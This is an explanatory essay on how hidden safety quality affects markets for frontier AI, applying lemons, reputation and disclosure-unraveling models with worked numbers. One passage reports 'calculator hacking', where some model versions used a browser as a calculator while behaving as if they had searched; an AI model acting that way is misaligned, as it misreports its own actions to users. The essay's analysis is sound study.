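# Disclosure of Safety Practices by Frontier AI Developers When Buyers Cannot Observe Quality

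## What buyers cannot observe about an AI developer's safety

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best. A developer's safety practices are its tests for dangerous abilities, its safeguards against misuse, its protection of models against theft and its rules on who can delay a release. Disclosure means that information about these practices reaches people outside the company, whether the company volunteers it, a law compels it or an employee leaks it.

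Buyers depend on disclosure because they cannot watch the developer's work. Economists have written since the 1970s about sellers who know more than their customers about quality, usually with car mechanics and doctors as examples, and most of the terms below come from that work. An AI developer knows much more than its buyers about its system's safety, but its own knowledge also has large gaps. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) warned in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that measuring a system's safety may be extremely difficult even for people who understand its technical details.

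### Who the buyers are

Askell and her co-authors list individuals, private companies and public institutions as the customers for AI. Some of these companies buy a finished tool, and others buy AI to build into their own products.

A consumer who pays for a chatbot can do little more than try it on questions whose answers she already knows and stop paying if it disappoints her. A firm that buys access for its staff can run a trial on its own documents, send the developer a list of security questions and negotiate the contract, although the developer still supplies the answers to those questions.

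Firms that build products on a model can test it extensively. Their software can send it thousands of test requests overnight through a programming interface, record every answer, and repeat the tests when the developer changes the model. The firms can also hire people to attack it. But they cannot see how the model behaves for other customers, what the developer found in its own tests, or how the developer decided those findings were good enough to release the model.

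Governments also buy AI, and some can learn about its safety from their own public testing bodies. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems those tests found. But a ministry that buys licences for its civil servants does not necessarily see the results.

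### Four meanings of "safety"

People use the word "safety" for at least four things, and a buyer who is well informed about one may know nothing about the others.

Reliability for the user is the most familiar of the properties that buyers cannot observe. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) defines it as sustained performance of a required service under stated conditions, and distinguishes it from safety (freedom from intolerable harm) and security (protection against threats, including deliberate attack). Reliability depends on the user as much as on the model, because two people who run the same software encounter its faults at different rates. Zhao cites a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such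 faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A count of known faults is therefore a poor guide to reliability, and so is a benchmark score, unless someone can show that the benchmark's tasks resemble the buyer's own.

Resistance to misuse is how hard it is for a person with bad intentions to get the model's help with, say, a cyberattack or a poison. It is a matter of degree. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, sent models the same harmful requests many times and found that a request the model nearly always refuses can still occasionally produce useful instructions. Resistance to misuse can also make a model less reliable, for example when it refuses a chemist's legitimate question.

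A third meaning of safety covers the developer's internal practices. Askell and her co-authors include testing during development, studying a system's social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon a project that is not safe enough. Brundage and colleagues add information security and how a company makes safety decisions. They argue for looking at the whole organisation because a model can do harm while only the developer's staff are using it.

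The last category is the risk of rare but large harm, such as the failure of an AI system connected to critical infrastructure. It overlaps with reliability and resistance to misuse, because such harm may begin as an ordinary malfunction or as misuse. It is a separate category because buyers can infer almost nothing about this risk from the average quality of a model's answers.

### Search, experience and credence qualities

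Economists sort the qualities of a product by when the buyer can judge them. Phillip Nelson drew the original distinction, between search and experience qualities, in 1970. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) describes a search quality as one the buyer can determine by inspection before the purchase, like the style of a dress. Buyers can judge an experience quality, like the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only after the purchase. Their main power over experience qualities is deciding whether to buy again, which is effective when purchases are frequent and a bad tin costs little.

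Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added a further class, the credence quality, which the buyer cannot judge even after using the product. Their typical example was repair work, where the car runs again but the owner cannot tell whether it needed the new part. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a survey of later research, adds the taxi passenger in a strange city and the patient whose doctor earns more from one treatment than from another. It cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one of seven major operations. This gap is what one would expect if sellers sell more to people who cannot check, but it is only suggestive, because doctors may differ from other patients in health or in their taste for surgery.

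Reliability, one of the four meanings of safety, is mostly an experience quality. A firm that uses a model to sort invoices will know within weeks how often it gets them wrong. The exception is an error that the user cannot recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI of its own models, describes an example called "calculator hacking". Some versions of the model behind ChatGPT used their web browser as a calculator while behaving as if they had run a search. A user who received a correct sum had no reason to suspect this.

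Resistance to misuse is a credence quality for nearly everyone, meaning that buyers cannot judge it even after years of use, because ordinary customers never try to misuse the model. A firm can turn part of it into a search quality, which can be checked before purchase, by hiring people to attack the model before it signs a contract. If they fail, other attackers might still succeed, as might the same ones with more time.

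Internal practices are the clearest example of a credence quality, one that buyers cannot judge even after using the product. A customer can check before buying whether a developer has published a safety policy, but cannot tell from the model's answers whether the staff follow it. The risk of rare, large harm is in principle an experience quality, because buyers can see a disaster once it happens. Askell and her co-authors call reliance on this a "wait and see" strategy and object that buyers may learn of the risk only through irreversible damage. Until a disaster happens, buyers cannot judge this risk by using the product either.

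### Why use teaches little about rare harm

Suppose that a model fails in some serious way once in every 100,000 uses, and that a buyer uses it 1,000 times. If each use carries the same independent risk, the chance of seeing no failure at all is

(1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.99

or about 99%. Now suppose that a rival model is ten times safer and fails once in a million uses. The chance of a clean record with the rival is 99.9%. A buyer who began with even odds on which of two models was the safer one, and then had 1,000 clean uses of one of them, should raise the probability that this is the safer model from 50% to about 50.2%. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 uses without a failure.

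The result depends on how the failure rate compares with the number of uses. At one failure in 1,000, the same buyer would encounter no failures only 37% of the time, and so would usually learn something. A company whose product sends a model 10 million requests would encounter a 1-in-100,000 failure about 100 times. The failure is therefore an experience quality for that company, provided that somebody notices it, but a credence quality for the consumer.

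Some kinds of misbehaviour are too rare for a customer to measure from personal use. Williams and colleagues used AI graders to look for misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, they found 63.4 cases of harassment, 4.6 of extremist content and 3.7 of forbidden content about self-harm. The rate of extremist content had risen more than fivefold, from 0.8 with the earlier GPT-5.2. A user whose conversations matched the average would still have had a 95.5% chance of seeing no extremist content in 1,000 replies from the newer model, compared with 99.2% for the older one. These are a developer's measurements of its own products, and the graders make mistakes.

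Across society, the same failure rates can add up to many failures. Jones and colleagues note that safety tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of requests, while models in public use handle billions a day. A model that fails once in 100,000 requests fails 10,000 times in every billion. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives the example of two models that look equally good on a test. Over a million requests, the one that behaves properly 99.9% of the time fails 1,000 times, while the one that behaves properly 99.999% of the time fails 10 times.

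Developers have better data than their customers, but their tests can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues concede that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million; by the formula above, the simulation would miss it about nine times in ten. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the developer Anthropic, try to address this by measuring how close each test request comes to producing a bad answer and extrapolating from the worst of them. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. Such forecasts are useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model, though a factor of ten is a wide margin.

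Outsiders can do some of this work themselves. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of older chatbot conversations, instead of OpenAI's private records. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using the private data. They conclude that only developers have access to the strongest evidence about how a model will behave in public use.

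### Hidden type, hidden effort and harm to third parties

A buyer may not know what kind of seller this is, or what the seller is doing. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention in passing that experts may differ in ability and keep that knowledge to themselves, or may put in an amount of effort that the customer cannot observe.

Hidden type leads to adverse selection, in which worse sellers crowd out better ones because buyers cannot tell them apart. The standard economic model of this is the "market for lemons". Brundage and colleagues see this danger in frontier AI, where a careful developer pays for its precautions while a less cautious one can make similar claims for less money.

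Hidden effort leads to moral hazard, in which a seller takes less care because nobody can observe it. This can happen even if the company's character is no different from its rivals'. For example, a developer with an excellent safety team and a launch date three weeks away might cut its last round of testing from a month to a week. The model would look the same to customers either way. Brundage and colleagues describe similar pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Knowing that a company has been careful in the past helps a buyer judge its hidden type, but is much less useful for judging its hidden effort on the next model.

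An externality is a harm that falls on people outside the sale, so that neither buyer nor seller pays for it. Askell and her co-authors illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault. Brake failure can injure pedestrians as well as the driver who bought the car. Externalities can arise even when buyers are fully informed. A customer who knows how easily criminals can misuse a model may still buy it if it writes good code and the victims will be strangers. Better disclosure can in principle reduce adverse selection and moral hazard, which are problems of information, but it may not reduce an externality, because informed buyers may not care enough about harm to others.

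### How safety information reaches outsiders

Developers themselves write two of the usual sources of information about their safety, system cards and safety frameworks. A system card is a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, published when the model is released. A safety framework is a published policy on which risks call for which safeguards, and it covers what the company intends to do across many models. Brundage and colleagues point out that readers can rarely tell from such public information whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

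Third parties can also provide information about safety. An outside body may give a developer or a model a safety score, a grade or number that lets people compare it with others. In an audit, an independent party with access to non-public information checks the developer's claims and practices. A certificate is a certifier's formal statement that a company or product met a written standard when the certifier examined it.

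A developer may also send a report to a regulator, which can often demand more detail than the company would publish and may keep the report confidential. An incident report describes a harm or a near miss, and can come from the developer, a customer or a victim. A whistleblower is a current or former employee who reveals information the company has not disclosed, and is sometimes the only source on whether staff followed the published policy.

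## How hidden quality affects a market

Buyers who cannot judge a product have to guess how good it is, and they pay according to the guess. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to show how this can drive good products off the market. He asked why a car loses so much of its value as soon as it leaves the showroom. An owner soon learns whether a car is bad (a "lemon", in American slang), but a buyer cannot tell, so good and bad used cars sell for the same price. Owners of good cars then prefer to keep them.

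### Akerlof's argument, premise by premise

Suppose that a safe AI system is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 70 to supply, while an unsafe one is worth 40 and costs 30. Both are worth supplying, but the safe system creates a gain of 30 and the unsafe one a gain of only 10. Akerlof's argument needs five premises:

1. Systems differ in safety, and buyers care about the difference.
2. Each supplier knows whether its own system is safe.
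3. Buyers cannot tell before they pay, and no guarantee, brand name or licence tells them, so every system sells at the same price.
4. Buyers know what share of the systems on sale is safe, and will pay no more than the average system is worth.
5. Suppliers leave the market if the price does not cover their costs.

If 40% of the systems are safe, the average one is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 40 = 64. That is less than the 70 a safe system costs to supply, so suppliers of safe systems leave. Buyers realise that only unsafe systems remain and will now pay at most 40, which still leaves the suppliers of those systems a profit. Akerlof counts the lost trade as a cost of dishonesty, on top of whatever cheated buyers lose. Here the loss is 100 − 70 = 30 for every safe system that would otherwise have been sold.

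Whether the market collapses depends on the share of systems that are safe. If at least half are safe, the average system is worth 70 or more to buyers, and safe suppliers can stay. If 60% are safe, buyers will pay up to 76, and at that price a safe supplier makes a profit of 6 and an unsafe one makes 46.

With many grades of quality, the whole market can disappear. In Akerlof's example, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and every car is worth one and a half times as much to buyers as to its owner. At any price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A car of that quality is worth only three-quarters of p to a buyer. So no cars sell at any price, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does. Akerlof saw the same process in health insurance for people over 65, where higher premiums drive away the healthier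 applicants.

### When safety is a choice

A used car's quality is mostly fixed by the time its owner considers selling it, but an AI developer chooses how much to spend on making its system safe. A company that has already paid to train a frontier model is more likely to cut back on testing than to leave the industry. The used-car argument therefore fits AI better when it is about safety spending that buyers cannot see.

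In the example, 40 of extra spending turns an unsafe system into a safe one. Buyers cannot see the spending, so they will not pay more for it. At a price of 64, a developer that spends 70 loses 6 and one that spends 30 makes 34. At a price of 100, the first makes 30 and the second makes 70. Cutting the spending adds 40 to profit at any price, so every developer cuts it. Buyers who understand this expect an unsafe system and will pay no more than 40. Starting with mostly safe systems no longer helps, because their developers have the same reason to cut.

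*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) shows that a firm selling any kind of product always gains by supplying the lowest quality that buyers cannot tell from good quality before they buy, if competition holds the price of a good product down to its cost. Buyers need not be deceived in the end, because they come to expect this minimum quality and pay only for that, but those who want better quality cannot buy it.

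Askell and colleagues gave an early statement of the problem for AI in 2019. They wrote that customers cannot directly evaluate the safety of a complex machine-learning model, just as passengers cannot directly evaluate the safety of aviation software. Customers who cannot assess a system's risk cannot pay less for a riskier one or put pressure on the company that built it, so companies have a reason to invest too little in safety.

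Askell and her co-authors add that safety work takes time as well as money. If one developer cuts its testing to release sooner, its rivals fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs. Once all of them have done so, they are in roughly the same positions as before, but with riskier systems. The argument assumes an advantage to being first, which Askell and her co-authors concede may be weak, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research and from how the market responded to it. They also assume that companies care only about profit. They do not think this is true, but offer it as something like a worst case, since employees and managers who care about harm will mostly push towards more safety.

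### How well the premises fit frontier AI

Akerlof notes that the lemons problem goes away if buyers and sellers have the same estimates of quality, however vague. A developer may know little more than its customers about the chance of a failure that no test has ever produced. For such risks there may be no adverse selection, because nobody knows which systems are the lemons. But the developer does know how long it searched for such failures and how much it spent, so the problem of hidden spending remains even when everyone is uncertain how safe the resulting system is.

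Large customers can run their own tests, and this can protect smaller ones who buy the same model. Suppose a developer sells one model to everybody at 100, and some customers test it and refuse to buy if it is unsafe. The developer earns 30 per customer on a safe model, or 70 on an unsafe one that only customers who do not test will buy. Cutting safety is therefore more profitable unless testers make up at least four-sevenths of sales, about 57%, and a lower price raises that threshold. Even when enough customers test, this does not cover the developer's internal practices, which no customer can test.

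Akerlof described a market with many anonymous sellers, where the reward for good quality goes mostly to the group whose average improves. Only a few companies build frontier models, but this would help little if buyers could judge only the industry as a whole. If making a system safe adds 60 to its value and costs its developer 40, one of five equal-sized developers that did so would raise the average value by only 60/5 = 12. With two developers, the increase would be 30, still less than the cost. Having few sellers helps more because buyers know each company by name and can judge it by its own record.

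In Akerlof's model, buyers know how many lemons are on sale, but buyers of AI may overestimate how many systems are safe. If they think that 70% are safe when only 40% are, they will pay up to 82 and the safe suppliers will stay, but the average system will be worth 64. If every developer has cut its safety spending, the same buyers will pay 82 for systems worth 40. High prices and growing sales therefore don't show that buyers can observe quality. Experiments are needed to learn how real people form such beliefs, and researchers ran a laboratory version of a market with AI lemons in 2026.

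### How reputation can reward safety

Akerlof gave guarantees, brand names and licences as examples of institutions that counteract the lemons problem. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, but it rarely covers everything. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gives the example of a washing machine that is guaranteed for one year, though its owner expects it to last ten. A brand name lets customers retaliate by no longer buying from a company that has let them down.

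Klein and Leffler asked when the threat of losing customers is strong enough to stop a firm from cheating on quality. They assumed that if a firm cheats, buyers tell each other at once and at no cost, and nobody trusts it again. Even then, the threat is not enough at the competitive price, because a firm that sells good products at cost makes no profit on them and so loses nothing when its customers leave. Buyers have to pay more than the product costs, so that the firm has future profit to protect.

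Shapiro worked out how much more. If *c* is the cost of good quality, *c*₀ the cost of the lowest quality on the market and *r* the interest rate over the time between purchases, the price must be at least

*c* + *r*(*c* − *c*₀)

With yearly contracts and interest of 5%, a safe system in the example must sell for 70 + 0.05 × (70 − 30) = 72. The premium of 2 a year, continued indefinitely, is worth 2/0.05 = 40 today, which equals what the developer could gain by cutting its spending once. At a price of 71, the future premiums would be worth only 20, so the developer would cut its spending.

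The premium is also the return on having built a reputation (Shapiro 1983, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*). A developer with no record spends 70 but has to sell at the price of an unsafe system, which competition pushes down to 30. It loses 40 at the start and earns it back 2 at a time.

Klein and Leffler also explain why expensive advertising and lavish shopfronts can reassure buyers who learn nothing about the product from them. These investments lose their value if customers leave, so they work like a deposit. A frontier developer's brand works the same way. Its data centres are a weaker deposit because another company might rent them.

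### Why reputation works poorly for rare or untraceable failures

All this assumes that buyers find out. Shapiro considered what happens if they may not, and mentioned safety features as an example of something that is hard to detect even after purchase. If buyers have only a probability *d* of discovering the true quality in each period, the premium rises from *r*(*c* − *c*₀) to *r*(*c* − *c*₀)/*d*. For the safe system in the example:

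| Chance per year that buyers discover a cut in safety | Premium needed | Price of a safe system |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100% | 2 | 72 |
| 50% | 4 | 74 |
| 10% | 20 | 90 |
| 5% | 40 | 110 |
| 1% | 200 | 270 |

A buyer can gain 10 by paying 30 for an unsafe system worth 40, so the buyer will pay at most 90 for a safe system worth 100. Reputation therefore stops deterring developers in this market from selling unsafe systems as safe once the chance of discovery falls below 10% a year.

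Frequent failures are well above that threshold. For a customer with 1,000 uses a year, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses requires a premium of only about 3. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses requires a premium of 200, which nobody would pay, and the customer has only about a 1% chance of encountering it in a year. Even this calculation overstates how well reputation works, because it treats a single failure as proof that the developer cut its spending, when safe models also fail occasionally.

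Customers can detect rarer faults by pooling their records. If 300 of them did so, they would very probably see even the 1-in-100,000 fault within a year. Klein and Leffler made roughly this assumption when they let information travel freely. Pooling reveals failures that customers recognise and are willing to talk about, but not careless practices inside the developer that have not yet led to any failure.

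Delay also weakens reputation. In Shapiro's working paper, if buyers take several periods to discover quality, the premium grows roughly in proportion to the wait. In *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, Shapiro (1982) found that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards quality after a lag. When sellers choose their quality once and for all, they choose a lower level than fully informed buyers would get.

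*Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) gives a more hopeful result for customers who can judge quality only imperfectly, even after using the product. Better firms still end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. But this depends on some customers being dissatisfied, and those who never learn that a developer skipped a security review won't leave because of it.

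Other failures are visible but hard to trace. The victim of a well-written fraudulent email may suspect that a model wrote it but not know which developer's. Klein and Leffler point out that when buyers cannot identify the firm behind a bad product, the whole industry loses sales. If five developers split that loss equally, the careless one bears only a fifth of it, the same as each careful one.

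Reputation can also deter a company only up to a point, because the company can lose no more than everything it has. A disaster that costs a hundred times what the developer is worth deters it no more than one that would just bankrupt it, so Askell and her co-authors expect companies to give too little weight to extreme risks. They also consider a developer that expects to leap suddenly far ahead of its competitors. Its reward would depend very little on what customers thought of its last product, so the threat of lost sales would give it little reason to be careful.

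A minimum standard can make it easier for reputation to sustain quality. If a regulator forced every developer to spend at least 50 instead of 30, the most a developer could save by cheating would fall from 40 to 20, and every premium in the table would halve. Shapiro notes that the standard hurts buyers who would have preferred the cheaper product. It also requires a regulator that can observe quality when buyers cannot.

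### A model of the AI supply chain

Many people use frontier AI through another company's product, and this changes who has a reason to pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer, the provider, that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies with AI chatbots, and an agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the paper's basic model, the provider bears none of the cost of accidents.

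The provider moves first and decides how much to invest in safety. Each firm then bargains with it over the fee for access. Next, the firms decide how much safety training to add for their own products, and finally they choose how much to produce. A firm's cost per unit of output is

*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

where *n* is the provider's investment and *k* the firm's own, both measured in examples used for safety training. The cost of a perfectly trained model is *a*, and *b* is the extra cost from accidents when there is no additional training. The exponent ρ, which is below 1, reflects the fact that the provider's general training is less useful for a firm's particular task than the firm's own data. The exponent β determines how quickly more training reduces accidents.

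**Firms may invest more in safety than is best for industry profit.** A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals. The firm gains from all of that business, but much of it is only a transfer within the industry. Under Tsoy's formulas, with five firms whose products are fairly close substitutes (γ = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, each firm aims for about 1.5 times the safety investment that would maximise the industry's total profit.

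Tsoy also calculates the level of investment that is best for "market welfare", which is industry profit plus consumers' gains from cheaper and more plentiful products. In the same five-firm example, however, the firms fall about 3% short of that level. Adding competitors does not necessarily make products safer, because each firm earns less profit and so gains less from cutting accident costs. Going from two firms to five in the example lowers each firm's target by about 17%.

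The provider may invest too little in making its model safer. Its investment benefits all the firms, and they would pay higher fees for a safer model. But the provider has to spend the money before it negotiates, and it then secures only part of the benefit. If it gets half, with a flat subscription fee and ρ = 0.5, it invests a quarter of what would be best for the industry, as long as the firms are still adding training of their own. Together, the firms would gain by paying the provider to invest more, but they don't make such a deal because they bargain separately.

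In this range the final products are no less safe, because the firms make up the whole shortfall. But each firm wastes money on training that the provider could have done once. The products can be less safe when the provider does all the safety work and the firms add none. Tsoy says only that the provider may invest too little. It does not always do so, because competition also makes the firms willing to pay more for a safer model, and in some markets this outweighs the provider's small share of the benefit.

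These results depend on assumptions that remove most of the problem Akerlof described. The firms know how much the provider has invested in safety when they negotiate the fee. If they could not see this investment, increasing it would not raise the fee, and the provider would have no reason to invest more, like the developer whose hidden spending does not raise its price. Consumers in the model respond only to price and quantity, not safety. The model assumes that accidents harm firms through lost reputation or a penalty. Tsoy's measure of market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, though an appendix adds it.

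Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks from the model, which covers smaller errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, that become steadily rarer with more training data. The model is a reason to expect competition to produce polite and accurate travel chatbots, but not to expect competition to reduce the risk that an AI model helps someone make a weapon.

### When buyers can see the danger but do not bear the harm

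In the original example, buyers would pay up to 100 for a system they knew was safe. Credible disclosure lets them identify safe systems, so safe suppliers can charge enough to cover their costs of 70.

In a variation of this example, the unsafe system harms only other people, so both systems are worth 90 to the buyer. The costs are still 70 for the safe system and 30 for the unsafe one, and the expected harm to strangers from the unsafe system is 60. If each system sells at cost, the buyer gains 20 from the safe one and 60 from the unsafe one, and so chooses the unsafe one. After subtracting the strangers' loss, the unsafe system creates no net gain, whereas the safe one would have created 20. A buyer who had read every test result and knew all this would still choose the unsafe system, so publishing more results would not change the choice.

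This is an externality, and the usual remedy is to make the buyer or seller pay for the harm. If the law charged the seller 60 for each unsafe system, supplying one would cost 90, and buyers would choose the safe system at 70. In Tsoy's model, too, higher fines for accidents generally lead to more investment in safety. But moving existing liability from the firms to the provider has no effect in the model, because the provider recovers the money through higher fees.

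Askell and her co-authors note that AI products can harm people who did not buy them. A court system may buy software that predicts whether people accused of crimes will reoffend, for example, but the accused suffer from its biases. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, spread so widely that it is hard to hold any one company responsible. They think drug companies avoid a race to the bottom on safety mainly because regulation, liability and market pressure have made them pay for more of the harm they cause. Microsoft asked for regulation of facial recognition on similar grounds, since a company that was alone in paying for safeguards against misuse might never recover the cost.

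Many risks from frontier AI combine both problems. A firm that buys a model may be the target of fraud that the same model makes easier. It will pay for safeguards to the extent that they protect it from that fraud, if it can tell which models have them, but it has much less reason to pay to protect everyone else. Disclosure can still help others indirectly by giving courts and regulators the evidence they need to impose a charge or a rule. However, Askell and her co-authors warn that some harms could be too large for any company or insurer to cover, which limits what charges can achieve.

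## Why silence about safety should count as bad news, and when it does not

In Akerlof's used-car market, the owner of a good car cannot prove that it is good. But a developer with good safety results may be able to publish them in enough detail for someone to check. A disclosure is verifiable if the developer can withhold it but cannot fake it. When developers can make such disclosures, buyers can also learn something about those that don't.

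### How the argument works

Suppose many developers have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score and can publish proof of it at no cost. Buyers pay each developer an amount equal to what they believe its score to be.

If every developer is silent, buyers expect average quality and pay each developer 50. A developer at 80 can then gain 30 by publishing, and every other developer above 50 also gains. Once they have published, buyers know that a silent developer lies between 0 and 50, so they pay it 25. Developers between 25 and 50 then do better by publishing, and the price paid to those still silent falls to 12.5. After seven rounds, only developers below 0.8 are still silent. In the end, only the developer at 0 has no reason to publish.

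We can reach the same answer by looking for a developer that is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. If its figure is *t* and every developer below it is silent, it gets *t* by publishing and the average of the silent group, *t*/2, by staying silent. These are equal only when *t* = 0. Buyers and developers who can work this out do not need to go through the rounds.

Economists call this argument unraveling. *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification* (Viscusi 1978) gave an early version, and *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) developed it further. As in the lemons problem, buyers judge unidentified sellers by their average quality, but here the best sellers identify themselves instead of leaving the market, which lowers the average quality of those still unidentified.

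Milgrom's reasoning also covers statements that are true but vague. A developer at 60 could truthfully say its figure is "above 30". A sceptical buyer assumes the lowest figure that fits the statement and pays 30, so the developer does better by giving the exact number. Buyers who reason this way would count it as partial silence if a developer's system card reported "strong performance" on a safety test without a number.

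Unraveling would also solve much of the problem of hidden spending. In the earlier example, a developer that spent 40 to raise its system's value by 60 earned nothing extra, because buyers could not see the difference. If it can prove the difference for free, it earns the 60. But full disclosure follows only under some demanding conditions:

- Disclosure costs the developer nothing.
- Buyers, or somebody they trust, can check what it discloses.
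- Everyone knows that the developer has the information.
- Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.
- Buyers agree on which results are better.

### When disclosure has a cost

Suppose that publishing costs the developer 15. A developer at *t* now keeps *t* − 15 if it publishes and still gets *t*/2 if it stays silent with everyone below it. It is indifferent when

*t* − 15 = *t*/2, so *t* = 30

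All developers below 30 stay silent, and buyers pay them 15 each. A developer at 40 publishes because it keeps 25. A developer at 28 stays silent because publishing would leave it with 13, even though it is nearly twice as safe as buyers suppose. Silence is still bad news, because the silent developers are the least safe group, but it no longer means that a developer is the worst of all.

Jovanovic (1982) analysed costs of this kind in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*. Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, considered the harm a company suffers when competitors use what it publishes. The distinction matters for AI because a developer writes a safety report only once, so the cost per sale falls as sales grow. With ten times as many sales, the 15 per sale in the example would fall to 1.5, and the threshold would fall to 3. For a company with millions of customers, the cost of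 preparing a report should keep very few results private. The harm from competitors may not shrink in the same way, because the company with the most sales may also have the most to lose.

The cost of disclosure also weakens the reward for becoming safer. A silent developer that improves from 10 to 25 gains nothing, because publishing would still leave it worse off than staying silent. The money spent on disclosure may also be partly wasted. With 100 developers, 70 pay 15 each to publish, a total of 1,050, while buyers pay the same 5,000 overall as if everyone stayed silent. Disclosure is worth that expense to society only if it changes something else, such as which systems people buy or how much developers spend on safety.

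All of this assumes that buyers will pay for safety. They may pay little for protection that mostly benefits other people, as the previous section's example of harm to strangers showed. If buyers pay only 0.2 for each point of safety, the condition becomes 0.2*t* − 15 = 0.1*t*, which gives *t* = 150. No developer is that safe, so none publishes. With a disclosure cost of 15, no developer publishes unless buyers pay more than 0.3 per point. Below that level, buyers learn nothing from silence, because every developer is silent, however safe it is.

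### When nobody can check the claim

If buyers cannot check a claim and a false one carries no penalty, every developer can claim to be at 100. Buyers then learn nothing from the claims and pay everyone 50, so a silent developer looks no worse than one that claims 100. Grossman's paper covers warranties as well as statements because a warranty gives buyers some protection in this case by making a seller that exaggerates pay for the repairs.

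Outsiders can test only some of the claims that AI developers publish. A customer with access to a model can rerun a published benchmark if the developer releases the questions and the exact instructions it gave the model, but no outsider can check the developer's statement that its staff spent six weeks looking for dangerous abilities. Silence about benchmark results is therefore more informative than silence about the staff's search, unless an auditor or a regulator can verify that work.

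### When the developer may have nothing to disclose

A silent developer might not have run the test. Dye (1985) showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that this possibility can let firms hide bad results by staying silent, even if publishing is free.

Take 200 developers, of which 100 have a test result and 100 have none and cannot prove that they have none. In both groups true safety is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Suppose that the developers with results below *t* hide them. There are *t* of these, with an average of *t*/2, and buyers cannot distinguish them from the 100 without results, whose average is 50. The average of all the silent developers is

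(100 × 50 + *t* × *t*/2)/(100 + *t*)

A developer at *t* is indifferent when this average equals *t*. Multiplying out gives

*t*² + 200*t* − 10,000 = 0, so *t* = 100(√2 − 1) ≈ 41.4

Developers with results below about 41 therefore withhold them, and buyers pay about 41 for a system whose developer discloses no result. Developers that never ran the test get the same price, even though their systems are worth 50 on average.

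What buyers should infer from silence depends on how common testing is:

| Share of developers with a result | Results below this are hidden | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

If half of developers have test results, most of those that stay silent have none to withhold, but if 99% have results, nine in ten silent developers are withholding them. A rule requiring every developer to run the test would push the threshold below which developers withhold results towards zero, without requiring anyone to publish. An outside testing body could have a similar effect by announcing which models it had tested, even if it kept the results confidential.

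An AI developer's silence is stronger evidence of danger on some questions than on others. A developer may not know how often its model fails in very rare ways, so its silence on that point is weak evidence. But it certainly knows how many weeks it spent testing, whether an outside group took part, and who could have delayed the release, so ignorance can't explain its silence about those.

### When buyers want different things

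Nearly everyone would prefer a model that never helps to make a weapon, but buyers disagree on other matters. In a simple example, each model has a strictness score from 0 (it refuses almost no request) to 100 (it refuses at the slightest doubt). Half of buyers are schools, which value a model at its strictness score. The other half are chemistry laboratories, which value it at 100 minus that score.

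If a developer is silent, schools and laboratories both expect a figure of 50 and pay 50. Suppose a developer at 80 publishes its figure. It can charge 80 and sell only to schools, which brings in an average of 40 per potential customer, or charge 20 and sell to everybody. Even if it could charge schools 80 and laboratories 20, it would average 50, the same as if it had stayed silent. If we ignore the cost of serving customers, no developer gains by publishing, including those at 0 and 100. Buyers would choose better with the figures, but they cannot conclude from silence that a model is too strict or too permissive.

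### Whether people treat silence as bad news

Unraveling also depends on how suspicious buyers are. Suppose again that disclosure is free and every developer has a result, but a fifth of buyers naively assume that a silent developer is average, at 50. If the price reflects the average opinion, a silent developer receives 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × *t*/2, and the threshold *t* is 16.7. If half of buyers are naive, the threshold is 33.3. Even a minority of trusting buyers is therefore enough to protect the least safe developers, at the expense of all buyers, because sceptical buyers pay the same market price.

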